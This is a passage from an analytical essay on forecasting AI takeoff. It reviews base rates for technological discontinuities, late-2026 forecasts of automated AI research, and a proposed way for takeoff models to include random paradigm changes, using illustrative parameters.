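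The 38 trends contain 88 discontinuities, of which 14 are both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14 discontinuities. The table shows four of the ten events and the two trends that concern AI.

| Development | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
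| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of delivering a military payload | 351 |
| A new class of superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in image recognition | less than 10 |
| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Playing strength | never more than 10 |

Of the trends, 32% had at least one large, robust jump. That share is too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

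In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere reduces this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about discontinuities. Sempere judged that 12 of them had a big discontinuity and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That leaves 4 in 50, which Sempere rounds to 10%. For AI, Sempere raises the probability to about 30% and, if AI is a technology that has discontinuities, estimates a 2% chance of one each year. Together these estimates imply about a 5% chance over ten years. Sempere admits that the increase for AI doesn't follow from any principle, and adds that the estimates may apply only while people do the research.

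The answer also depends on whether AI is one technology or a family of them. In a reply to Sempere, a member of the AI Impacts team notes that a broad field such as robotics contains many technologies, so it is more likely to have a jump somewhere. But many of those jumps would affect only a small part of the field.

### Jumps and changes of paradigm

These rates describe jumps, and a change of paradigm need not cause a jump. AlexNet's success in 2012 helped make deep learning the leading approach in AI, yet AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend. That comparison with the trend is weak because only two years of earlier results were available. The chess record ends in 2018, so it leaves out the jump in 2020 when Stockfish's developers added neural networks.

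The hundred-year threshold is also far too high for a field that moves as fast as AI. Effective compute has recently grown by about 1 OOM a year, so a large discontinuity would be a jump of about 100 OOMs, well beyond Forethought's highest ceiling. A new design that crossed Davidson's whole 4-OOM gap overnight would be four years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity. Byrnes's hypothetical brain-like design, at 13.7 OOMs, would count as a moderate one. The rarity of hundred-year jumps is therefore little reason to expect a smooth takeoff.

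A takeoff modeller may learn more from changes in the rate of progress, which appear in a takeoff model as changes of slope. Grace (2020), in a summary of the AI Impacts results, counts 15 trends out of 38 in which the rate changed sharply at least once. In 14 of the 15, a change coincided with a discontinuity. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The rate of increase in the land speed record changed even more, from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of the long-run trend.

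Grace also describes how a jump can come from steady progress that nobody is measuring. Aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. By the time one could, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. A forecaster who followed only ships would have been surprised, but might not have been if they had also followed the range and speed of aeroplanes. If Greenblatt is right that a new AI paradigm will first appear in poor versions, tracking those could give a similar warning.

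AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) finds no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in other technologies, though it calls the question open. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost everything people can.) It considers an argument similar to Byrnes's, that if intelligence depends mainly on one simple algorithm, researchers might find it in a single step and gain a great deal at once. AI Impacts answers that large jumps have been rare even though people have invented many simple things. It adds that deep learning may already be the simple algorithm, in which case the remaining work is mostly adding hardware.

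This reply is a reasonable starting point, but it needs evidence that simple inventions rarely cause jumps, and the study did not sort its cases by simplicity. AI Impacts also called the base rate extremely low when it had verified only about five cases. After the full count, Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

A base rate can also describe how long things last. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses the rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. A simple formula with this property is

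$$P(\text{lasts another } t \text{ years}) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

where $T$ is the trend's age. The modellers apply their rule to benchmark trends, but it could apply to paradigms too. Counting from AlexNet, deep learning has led the field for about 14 years, so the formula gives an 82% chance that it will still do so in three years. Now suppose automated researchers fit 30 years' worth of research into those three years. If paradigms age with research instead of with the calendar, the chance falls to 32%.

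The same problem affects AI Impacts' rates. The trends it studied had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, yet such jumps supplied 14% of all progress on average. A jump during a takeoff therefore looks negligibly unlikely if its chance is measured per year, but a serious possibility if it is measured per unit of progress. It is impossible to tell from history which measure is better for AI, because no earlier technology sped up its own research as much as AI would in a takeoff.

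### How modellers correct their own output

Davidson widened the results of the Full Takeoff Model by eye in 2023, and Lifland and Kokotajlo did much the same with the AI Futures Model in December 2025:

| Quantity | Model | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's median date for full automation of coding | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Lifland's 90th percentile for that date | 2062 | 2085 |
| Lifland's chance of superintelligence within one year after that | 26% | 30% |
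| Lifland's chance of superintelligence within three years after that | 43% | 60% |
| Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding | 2029 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher | 2030 | 2031 |

Lifland moved the dates later mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of data, which the model doesn't represent separately. Lifland was more willing to do this because a similar adjustment to an older model, which moved its median from December 2028 to 2030 on instinct, looked more accurate by late 2025. Lifland also made takeoff faster, largely because the model omits the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. None of these main reasons is a change of paradigm, although the unknown mistakes could involve a change of paradigm.

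Kokotajlo doubts most claims about the limits of the current paradigm, because deep learning has overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. He makes exceptions for continual learning and data efficiency. On either, the field may have covered only a small part of the distance to human level, or it may be only a few years away.

Kokotajlo describes workarounds that might let AI automate research before anyone closes these gaps. A company could train its models on the combined experience of all its deployed agents, which would partly make up for how little each agent learns from one example. It could also substitute for continual learning by giving agents very large stores of notes and updating their weights often. This is a coherent alternative to waiting for a new paradigm, but it works only if the workarounds are good enough for research, where much of the difficulty lies in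 unfamiliar problems.

The adjustment is crude. Kokotajlo delays the milestones by a year and widens the range, which leaves a 6% chance that AGI has still not arrived in 2050. Nobody can tell how much of either change represents the possibility that a learning method is missing.

Kokotajlo also questions the model's tendency to pair early automation with fast takeoff. If automation comes late, companies will already have vast amounts of compute, and the first methods to succeed will probably waste much of it. Removing that waste could then bring very rapid gains. A model that represented a missing paradigm only as a delay would leave out this effect.

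### What researchers expect

A wider group of experts might be less attached to one model. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

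Fifteen of them distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Some called the missing skill creativity or research taste. Two thought AI could easily produce many ideas but would have difficulty telling good ones from bad ones. One doctoral student said this might be hard to learn because most ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Even human experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the valuable ones.

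The same student doubted that current language models could have paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can identify such an idea before it succeeds. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and described research as an enormous search through the settings and choices that affect a model's performance. The two may be talking about different things, because a search of this kind can improve a design for a long time without producing a replacement.

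Interviewees mentioned compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers have seen the fastest progress firsthand, but companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and they have to impress investors. Academics have less commercial reason to promote AI progress, but some said that their culture rewards criticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a researcher's reputation.

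The numbers provide little evidence about AI researchers in general, because few of those invited took part, ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, and one researcher developed the categories alone. Field and colleagues do not claim to have found a consensus. The interviews also predate the agents of 2026, but their main distinction has held up fairly well, since agents in later tests were better at engineering than at choosing directions.

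### Forecasts in autumn 2026

By the end of 2026, several forecasters had moved their predicted dates much earlier. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for the AI Futures Project, that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

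Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They therefore tried several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
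| Extending the growth in self-reported gains in productivity | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extending the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only simulations of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods' agreement supports the forecast less than it seems to, because several of them use the same recent evidence about Anthropic. All of them extend measurements of today's systems, so the forecast depends on the present paradigm continuing until AI automates research.

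Patel announced a similar change of mind three days later. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence would take at least most of a decade. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had long argued that current models lack basic learning abilities, and he still thinks they are worse than people at most work. But he thinks narrow systems could automate AI research because machines can check many of its results, as they can in mathematics. Those systems could then produce more general ones.

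A critic objected that choosing the right measure is most of the work. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that some measures are "agnostic for any given paradigm", such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. Patel adds that good learning algorithms tend to work well on tasks other than the one they were made for, as did the Transformer, which was invented for translation. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* makes the same point about algorithms that AI might design inside a data centre.

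Patel's forecast assumes that the present paradigm continues until research is automated. After that, it assumes neither the present paradigm nor a new one. His measures would help researchers recognise a better design once it worked, but would be less helpful in finding one, since a new design may score badly at first.

In a conversation with Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance that software alone will drive an explosion in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep accelerating research for many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. Kokotajlo expects AI's inefficient use of data to disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates.

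Erdil's estimate depends on the strength of the feedback loop, not on whether deep learning is replaced. A weak loop would slow progress in either case. He could still be wrong if a new paradigm needed little data or compute, because it would relax the limits he relies on.

Naam bases his doubts on measurements of how much AI currently helps to improve AI. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that this contribution would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just for the feedback loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures imply a much smaller shortfall, less than a factor of two. Naam wrote in September, before METR's assessment appeared. His forecast assumes the current paradigm will continue, since his data come from current methods, and he says that breakthroughs could change the outlook.

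None of the four forecasts requires somebody to find a new paradigm first, but some researchers think AI can't reach human level without one. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the AI publication Transformer quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling language models alone will not produce human-level AI. The article also finds little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working. Another Transformer article, *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, suggests that AI will probably need new paradigms to learn from much less data. Kokotajlo could accept that and still expect automated research in 2027.

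### How far to trust judgement

Judgement is most useful for finding what a model leaves out. Lifland's list of omissions and Kokotajlo's two gaps are specific enough for researchers to measure, and a modeller could later turn them into equations. Judgement can also justify a wider range of outcomes than the equations produce.

Expert judgement cannot provide a reliable arrival rate for new paradigms. Forecasters improve by making many predictions and learning how they turned out, but modern AI has had perhaps one change of paradigm, when deep learning took over. Nobody has a verifiable record of predicting such changes.

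Even forecasts about the present paradigm have been unstable. Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from 2031 to 2027 in less than eleven months. Lifland's experience shows that one success proves little. Lengthening the older model's dates looked wise in December 2025, but new evidence in November 2026 supported earlier dates.

The recent forecasts are also not independent of one another, so they do not count as separate confirmations. Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on METR's report, and Patel cited it first among the evidence that AI research was already speeding up. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted much of the evidence, and was about to sell shares to the public. That doesn't make METR's conclusion wrong.

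Not everyone moved as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, based on evidence that was already public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

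These forecasts can soon be tested, because Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil does not. If it does not arrive then, Erdil's view will look better, but the missed date alone will not establish the cause. The feedback loop may have been too weak, companies may have slowed down, or present methods may have lacked something that only a new paradigm could supply.

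## Building a takeoff model that allows a paradigm change

A takeoff model can include a paradigm change by switching, at a random moment in the simulation, to new values for the returns and limits of AI software. The hard part is choosing these values, since the switch itself is easy to program. The results depend most on whether new paradigms arrive as time passes or as research accumulates.

### Published models that come close

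*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a takeoff model that allows a paradigm change. It replaces the smooth progress of the growth law with separate improvements, which each multiply capability by some factor after a random wait. The more capable the AI, the shorter the average wait. With an $r$ of about 1.4 and improvements that each double capability, modelled capability reaches infinity after 19 months on average, and in 90% of runs it does so between about 10 and 32 months. Larger improvements make this time less predictable. Its standard deviation is about 10% of the mean if each improvement raises capability by 5%, 37% if each doubles it and 65% if each multiplies it by ten.

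In this model, chance affects when an explosion happens but not whether it happens. Every run explodes if $r$ is above 1, and none does otherwise, because the model has only one kind of improvement, which raises capability without changing $r$. A change of paradigm could change $r$.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) models growth as exponential while people do the engineering and hyperbolic once AI exceeds human intelligence. But this change of regime marks a change in who does the research rather than in the design of AI. The model's randomness consists of many small shocks, with no rare large ones.

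*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) models capability as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. Growth continues only if new breakthroughs add further curves, and the model has no rule for when they arrive. Its forecasting record is also poor so far. A simpler version, with a single S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons, put the midpoint in June 2025. An S-curve's limit is twice its value at the midpoint, so this implied a limit of a few hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

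Kokotajlo's idea is to include a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of the time-horizon trend. This is closer to what a modeller would need, but the AI Futures Model's main forecast leaves it out.

### An illustration with five added quantities

The numbers below illustrate how such a model behaves and are not a forecast. The model starts from Forethought's median case, in which $r$ begins at 1.2 and the first doubling of software takes 11 days. It assumes that present methods can improve software by at most 6 OOMs, the lowest ceiling in Forethought's range. Without a new paradigm, software gains 3.7 OOMs in one year and 4.4 in two.

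| Added quantity | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate, $h$ | Yearly rate at which researchers would find a workable new paradigm at the pace of research before automation | 0.05 |
| Jump | How much better the first usable version is than the best old system on the same chips | 1 OOM |
| Slope factor, $k$ | How many OOMs of progress in the old units each further OOM of efficiency in the new design is worth | 1.4 |
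| New ceiling | Distance from the starting level to the limits of the new paradigm | 12 OOMs |
| Delay | Time needed to rebuild tools, data and hardware | 6 months |

In each small step of time, the simulation does the following:

1. It improves the software as in the base model, with $r$ falling towards the present ceiling.
2. It draws a random number to decide whether a new paradigm arrives. The probability is $h \times m$ times the length of the step, where $m$ is how many times faster the search runs than before automation.
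3. After an arrival, it waits for the length of the delay, then applies the jump, the slope factor and the new ceiling.

There is little evidence on how often new paradigms arrive. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies the rule of thumb about how long trends last to deep learning, counting from 2010. This gives an equally important successor a 25% chance of arriving within about five years, and roughly a 6% chance in the next year. Sempere's estimate for large jumps in AI was about ten times lower, but a change of paradigm need not cause a jump. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that fundamental breakthroughs are hard to forecast from past trends because there have been so few.

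*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, argues that large jumps are rare in heavily optimised fields, because overall progress depends on many subproblems and a leap in one often adds little to the total. The argument concerns jumps relative to research inputs. The model should measure its jump the same way, because accelerating research can by itself look like a jump when progress is plotted against time. The jump could even be negative if the first versions of the new paradigm are as clumsy as Greenblatt expects.

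The slope factor comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, whose measured exponents differ by a factor of about 1.4. Forethought notes that its model may be too conservative if researchers find architectures that scale better than past ones. With a fixed supply of chips, a slope factor of 1.4 makes each efficiency gain worth 1.4 times as many doublings of software, so it raises the current pace and $r$ by 40% each. If the supply of chips also grew, the new slope would make each additional chip more valuable.

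There is no good evidence for the new ceiling, because Forethought's range covers all possible software and not any particular paradigm.

Sources disagree most about the delay. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, but *New Paradigms Won't Save You* attributes most of that time to scaling up, which laboratories have now done. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers must fit new algorithms to existing hardware and infrastructure, and concludes that overcoming the limits of current AI could take many years if it requires a major breakthrough. Even in the optimistic case, a new paradigm would probably need at least one full training run, which Chan and colleagues estimate can take up to three months or more at the frontier.

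### The clock that governs arrivals

The chance that a new paradigm arrives within $T$ years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-h\,m\,T}$$

If arrivals depend only on calendar time, $m$ is 1 and the chance of an arrival within a year is about 5%. If they depend on research, and research runs 8 times faster, as in Forethought's median case, one year includes eight years' worth of searching. The chance is then $1 - e^{-0.4}$, or about 33%, and the average wait falls from 20 years to two and a half.

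The choice of clock has a large effect on the upper tail. Suppose the new paradigm only raises the ceiling to 12 OOMs, and does so immediately. Software can then gain more than 6 OOMs within two years only if the new paradigm arrives in roughly the first 16 months. The probability of that is 6% with the calendar clock and 41% with the research clock. Doubling the arrival rate with the calendar clock would raise the probability only to 12%. As with the historical rates of jumps, it is hard to tell from past data which clock is right.

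In practice, AI will probably speed up only part of the search. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, to scientific work. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work $S$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the total speed-up is

$$m = \frac{1}{1 - f + f/S}$$

Suppose half of the search time goes to thinking and programming, which AI does 8 times as fast, and the other half goes to waiting for training runs. Then $m$ is only 1.8.

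| Share of the search that runs 8 times as fast | Overall speed-up | Average wait for a new paradigm | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 years | 5% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 11 years | 9% |
| 90% | 4.7 | 4 years | 21% |
| All | 8 | 2.5 years | 33% |

If half of the work stays at its old speed, even infinitely fast AI could only double the pace of the search, which keeps the chance below 10%. A modeller therefore needs to know what work the search for a paradigm involves. The last row is plausible if small experiments are enough to recognise a better design, but the second row is closer to the truth if only frontier-scale runs can reveal one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones treats the strength of such bottlenecks as a quantity to estimate, alongside the share of tasks that AI performs and its productivity at them. Amdahl's law assumes a strong bottleneck,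 because extra speed on one task can't replace time spent on another.

What the model counts as research also matters. Forethought's automated workforce supplies 900 times as much labour as the human one. If every hour of labour had the same chance of producing a new paradigm, the average wait would be eight days, which is hard to believe. If the chance depended instead on the number of experiments, and the stock of chips were fixed, the chance would stay at about 5% a year.

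Davidson faced the same choice in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, where he estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 from the effort researchers had already spent on it. His central figure was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researcher-years and 15% when he counted compute, though the compute version also gave half the weight to a later starting date. He combined the three versions with weights, lowering the weight of any version that made the absence of AGI so far surprising.

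For researchers and compute, Davidson counted each 1% increase in the total so far as one trial, according to Epoch AI's summary of his method, rather than giving each additional unit an equal chance. This assumes that discoveries take more and more effort. If the total had been growing by 25% a year, doing eight years' worth of research in one year would triple it, and the chance of a new paradigm would be 22% instead of 33%. With 900 times the labour, the chance would be about 70% instead of nearly 100%.

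The arrival rate should depend on research effort rather than software progress. In the base case, software doubles only four or five times in the second year, about as often as in a normal year before automation. A rate tied to software progress would therefore fall back to about 5% just when present methods were running out, even though the laboratory would still have its huge automated workforce. Laboratories would probably search harder at that point. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that they will avoid risky alternatives while language models keep improving, then try the proposals they already have once progress stops.

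The 33% figure assumes that the search runs at 8 times its old speed all year, but in Forethought's equations research effort grows during the simulation because better software keeps adding labour. If the arrival rate rose in step with the resulting speed of research, the chance of a new paradigm would pass 80% within six months, which is a reason to treat 33% as one point in a wide range.

### What each change does to the path

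In the table, each change occurs on its own, six months after automation, when software has gained 2.5 OOMs. When the ceiling rises, research switches to the 12-OOM path, starting from the level already reached.

| Change | OOMs gained after one year | OOMs gained after two years | Main effect on the range of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 4.4 | |
| Jump of 1 OOM | 4.1 | 4.5 | More chance of a very fast month, hardly any more total progress |
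| Slope factor of 1.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 | A longer upper tail, up to the old ceiling |
| Ceiling of 12 OOMs | 5.0 | 6.6 | A much longer upper tail for total progress |
| Ceiling of 12 OOMs after a six-month halt | 2.5 | 6.1 | More slow first years, but nearly as much progress by the end of the second |

Of the changes, the jump has the largest effect at first and the smallest later. It instantly moves software forward by four and a half months, but it leaves less room for growth under the old ceiling. A jump of 4 OOMs would exceed that ceiling, so a modeller who wants a large jump also has to raise the ceiling.

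The steeper slope has a longer-lasting effect. At the switch, it raises $r$ from about 0.7 to just under 1, so progress then slows only slightly but doesn't accelerate. With a slope factor of 2, $r$ would rise to about 1.4, and progress would accelerate for about one more OOM before slowing down again.

The last row assumes that work on the old design stops completely during the rebuild. If the laboratory keeps improving the old design in the meantime, software gains 3.7 OOMs in one year and 6.3 in two, so the delay reduces progress much less. A six-month delay of this kind still lowers the chance of gaining more than 6 OOMs in two years from 41% to 28%, because the new paradigm has to arrive earlier to reach that total.

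A delay matters more if it recurs in every round of improvement. Li and colleagues prove that in their version of the feedback loop, growth cannot become infinite by a finite date if there is any fixed lag between finding an improvement and using it in research. This is a precise case of Ord's argument about generation times. Growth can still be extremely fast. With an $r$ of 1.39 and a lag of three months, the number of OOMs gained doubles about every six months in the long run.

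### Too many parameters and too little data

A modeller who can add five quantities and choose the clock can produce almost any forecast. In the illustration, changing the clock moved one probability from 6% to 41% without any new evidence. A good fit provides little protection against this, as Ge and colleagues' model shows. It uses six parameters to describe the growth of 15 AI models, and Ge and colleagues concede that its advantage over METR's exponential curve is not a rigorous result, because their model has more parameters.

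Better data will not arrive soon. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer must see to tell accelerating progress from steady progress. This observer knows exactly how fast progress starts and how much each improvement would speed up the next. If each improvement doubles capability, their approximate formula gives about eight improvements, and by then nearly 90% of the expected time to the explosion has passed. Forecasters of paradigm changes know far less than this observer and have perhaps one case to learn from.

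Leaving out new paradigms is also a choice of parameters. A model that stops at the limits of present methods sets the arrival rate of new paradigms to zero. A model that has one distant ceiling and uses returns measured in deep learning assumes that successors arrive before present methods reach their limits and take no time or resources to adopt. Existing models already rely on guesses of this kind. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that only some of its parameter values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

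A sensible compromise is to add only the arrival rate, its clock and the new ceiling, which matter most for progress over two years. A modeller could then set the jump to zero and the slope factor to 1, and add a delay only when the first year matters. This version matches the expectation in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a new paradigm would take over where language models stop and continue at the same rate.

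The modeller should also show the result for each clock separately before averaging, since an average hides how much the clocks disagree. With equal weights on the calendar clock and the full research clock, the chance of a new paradigm in the first year is 19%. If none arrives, that is evidence against the faster clock, so its weight falls to 41% and the chance of a new paradigm in the second year falls to about 16%.

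### Widening the ranges instead

A simpler remedy, which often works, is to keep the old equations and widen the ranges for $r$ and the ceiling. In the illustration, raising the ceiling after six months gives 6.6 OOMs in two years, while a 12-OOM ceiling from the start gives 6.7. For a single forecast of total progress, made before automation, a range of possible ceilings is therefore a good substitute for a random early switch.

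A model without random breakthroughs can also work for slow outcomes. Li and colleagues compare the spread in waiting times caused by random timing with the spread caused by not knowing $r$. When they use a range for $r$ based on one published estimate, and count only the cases with $r$ above 1, the typical wait for the explosion is 17 months, but 15% of cases take more than five years and 7% take more than ten. The average wait is infinite because some values of $r$ are barely above 1. Random timing alone produces a much thinner tail, so a modeller who cares mainly about how late an explosion might come gains little by adding random breakthroughs.

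The shortcut of treating a possible paradigm change as uncertainty about the ceiling fails when the forecaster has to update. Suppose one modeller gives a 33% chance to a ceiling of 12 OOMs and 67% to a ceiling of 6, while another uses a ceiling of 6 and a 33% yearly chance of a new paradigm that raises it to 12. After a year, software has gained 3.7 OOMs, and each doubling takes 39 days instead of 11. Software would have gained 5.1 OOMs with the higher ceiling, so the first modeller concludes that the ceiling is almost certainly 6 and expects a total gain of about 4.4 OOMs by the end of the second year. The second modeller still expects a 33% chance that progress will speed up again during that year, if laboratories keep searching at the same pace. The two forecasts looked similar at the start, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether a slowdown means that the danger of rapid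 change has passed.

A wider range for $r$ also can't produce a stall followed by an acceleration, because each simulation draws one starting value of $r$, which can only fall from there. It can't represent a different form of growth either. In Ord's example, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of capability instead of a power of it, so growth keeps speeding up but capability never becomes infinite at a finite date. No value of $r$ in the standard growth law can reproduce this.

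The shortcut also can't show how a decision would change the risk, because a fixed spread of ceilings would give the same chance of a distant ceiling whatever anyone decided. If a government or a company halved the speed of automated research, the chance of a new paradigm within a year would fall from 33% to 18% with the research clock and stay at 5% with the calendar clock.
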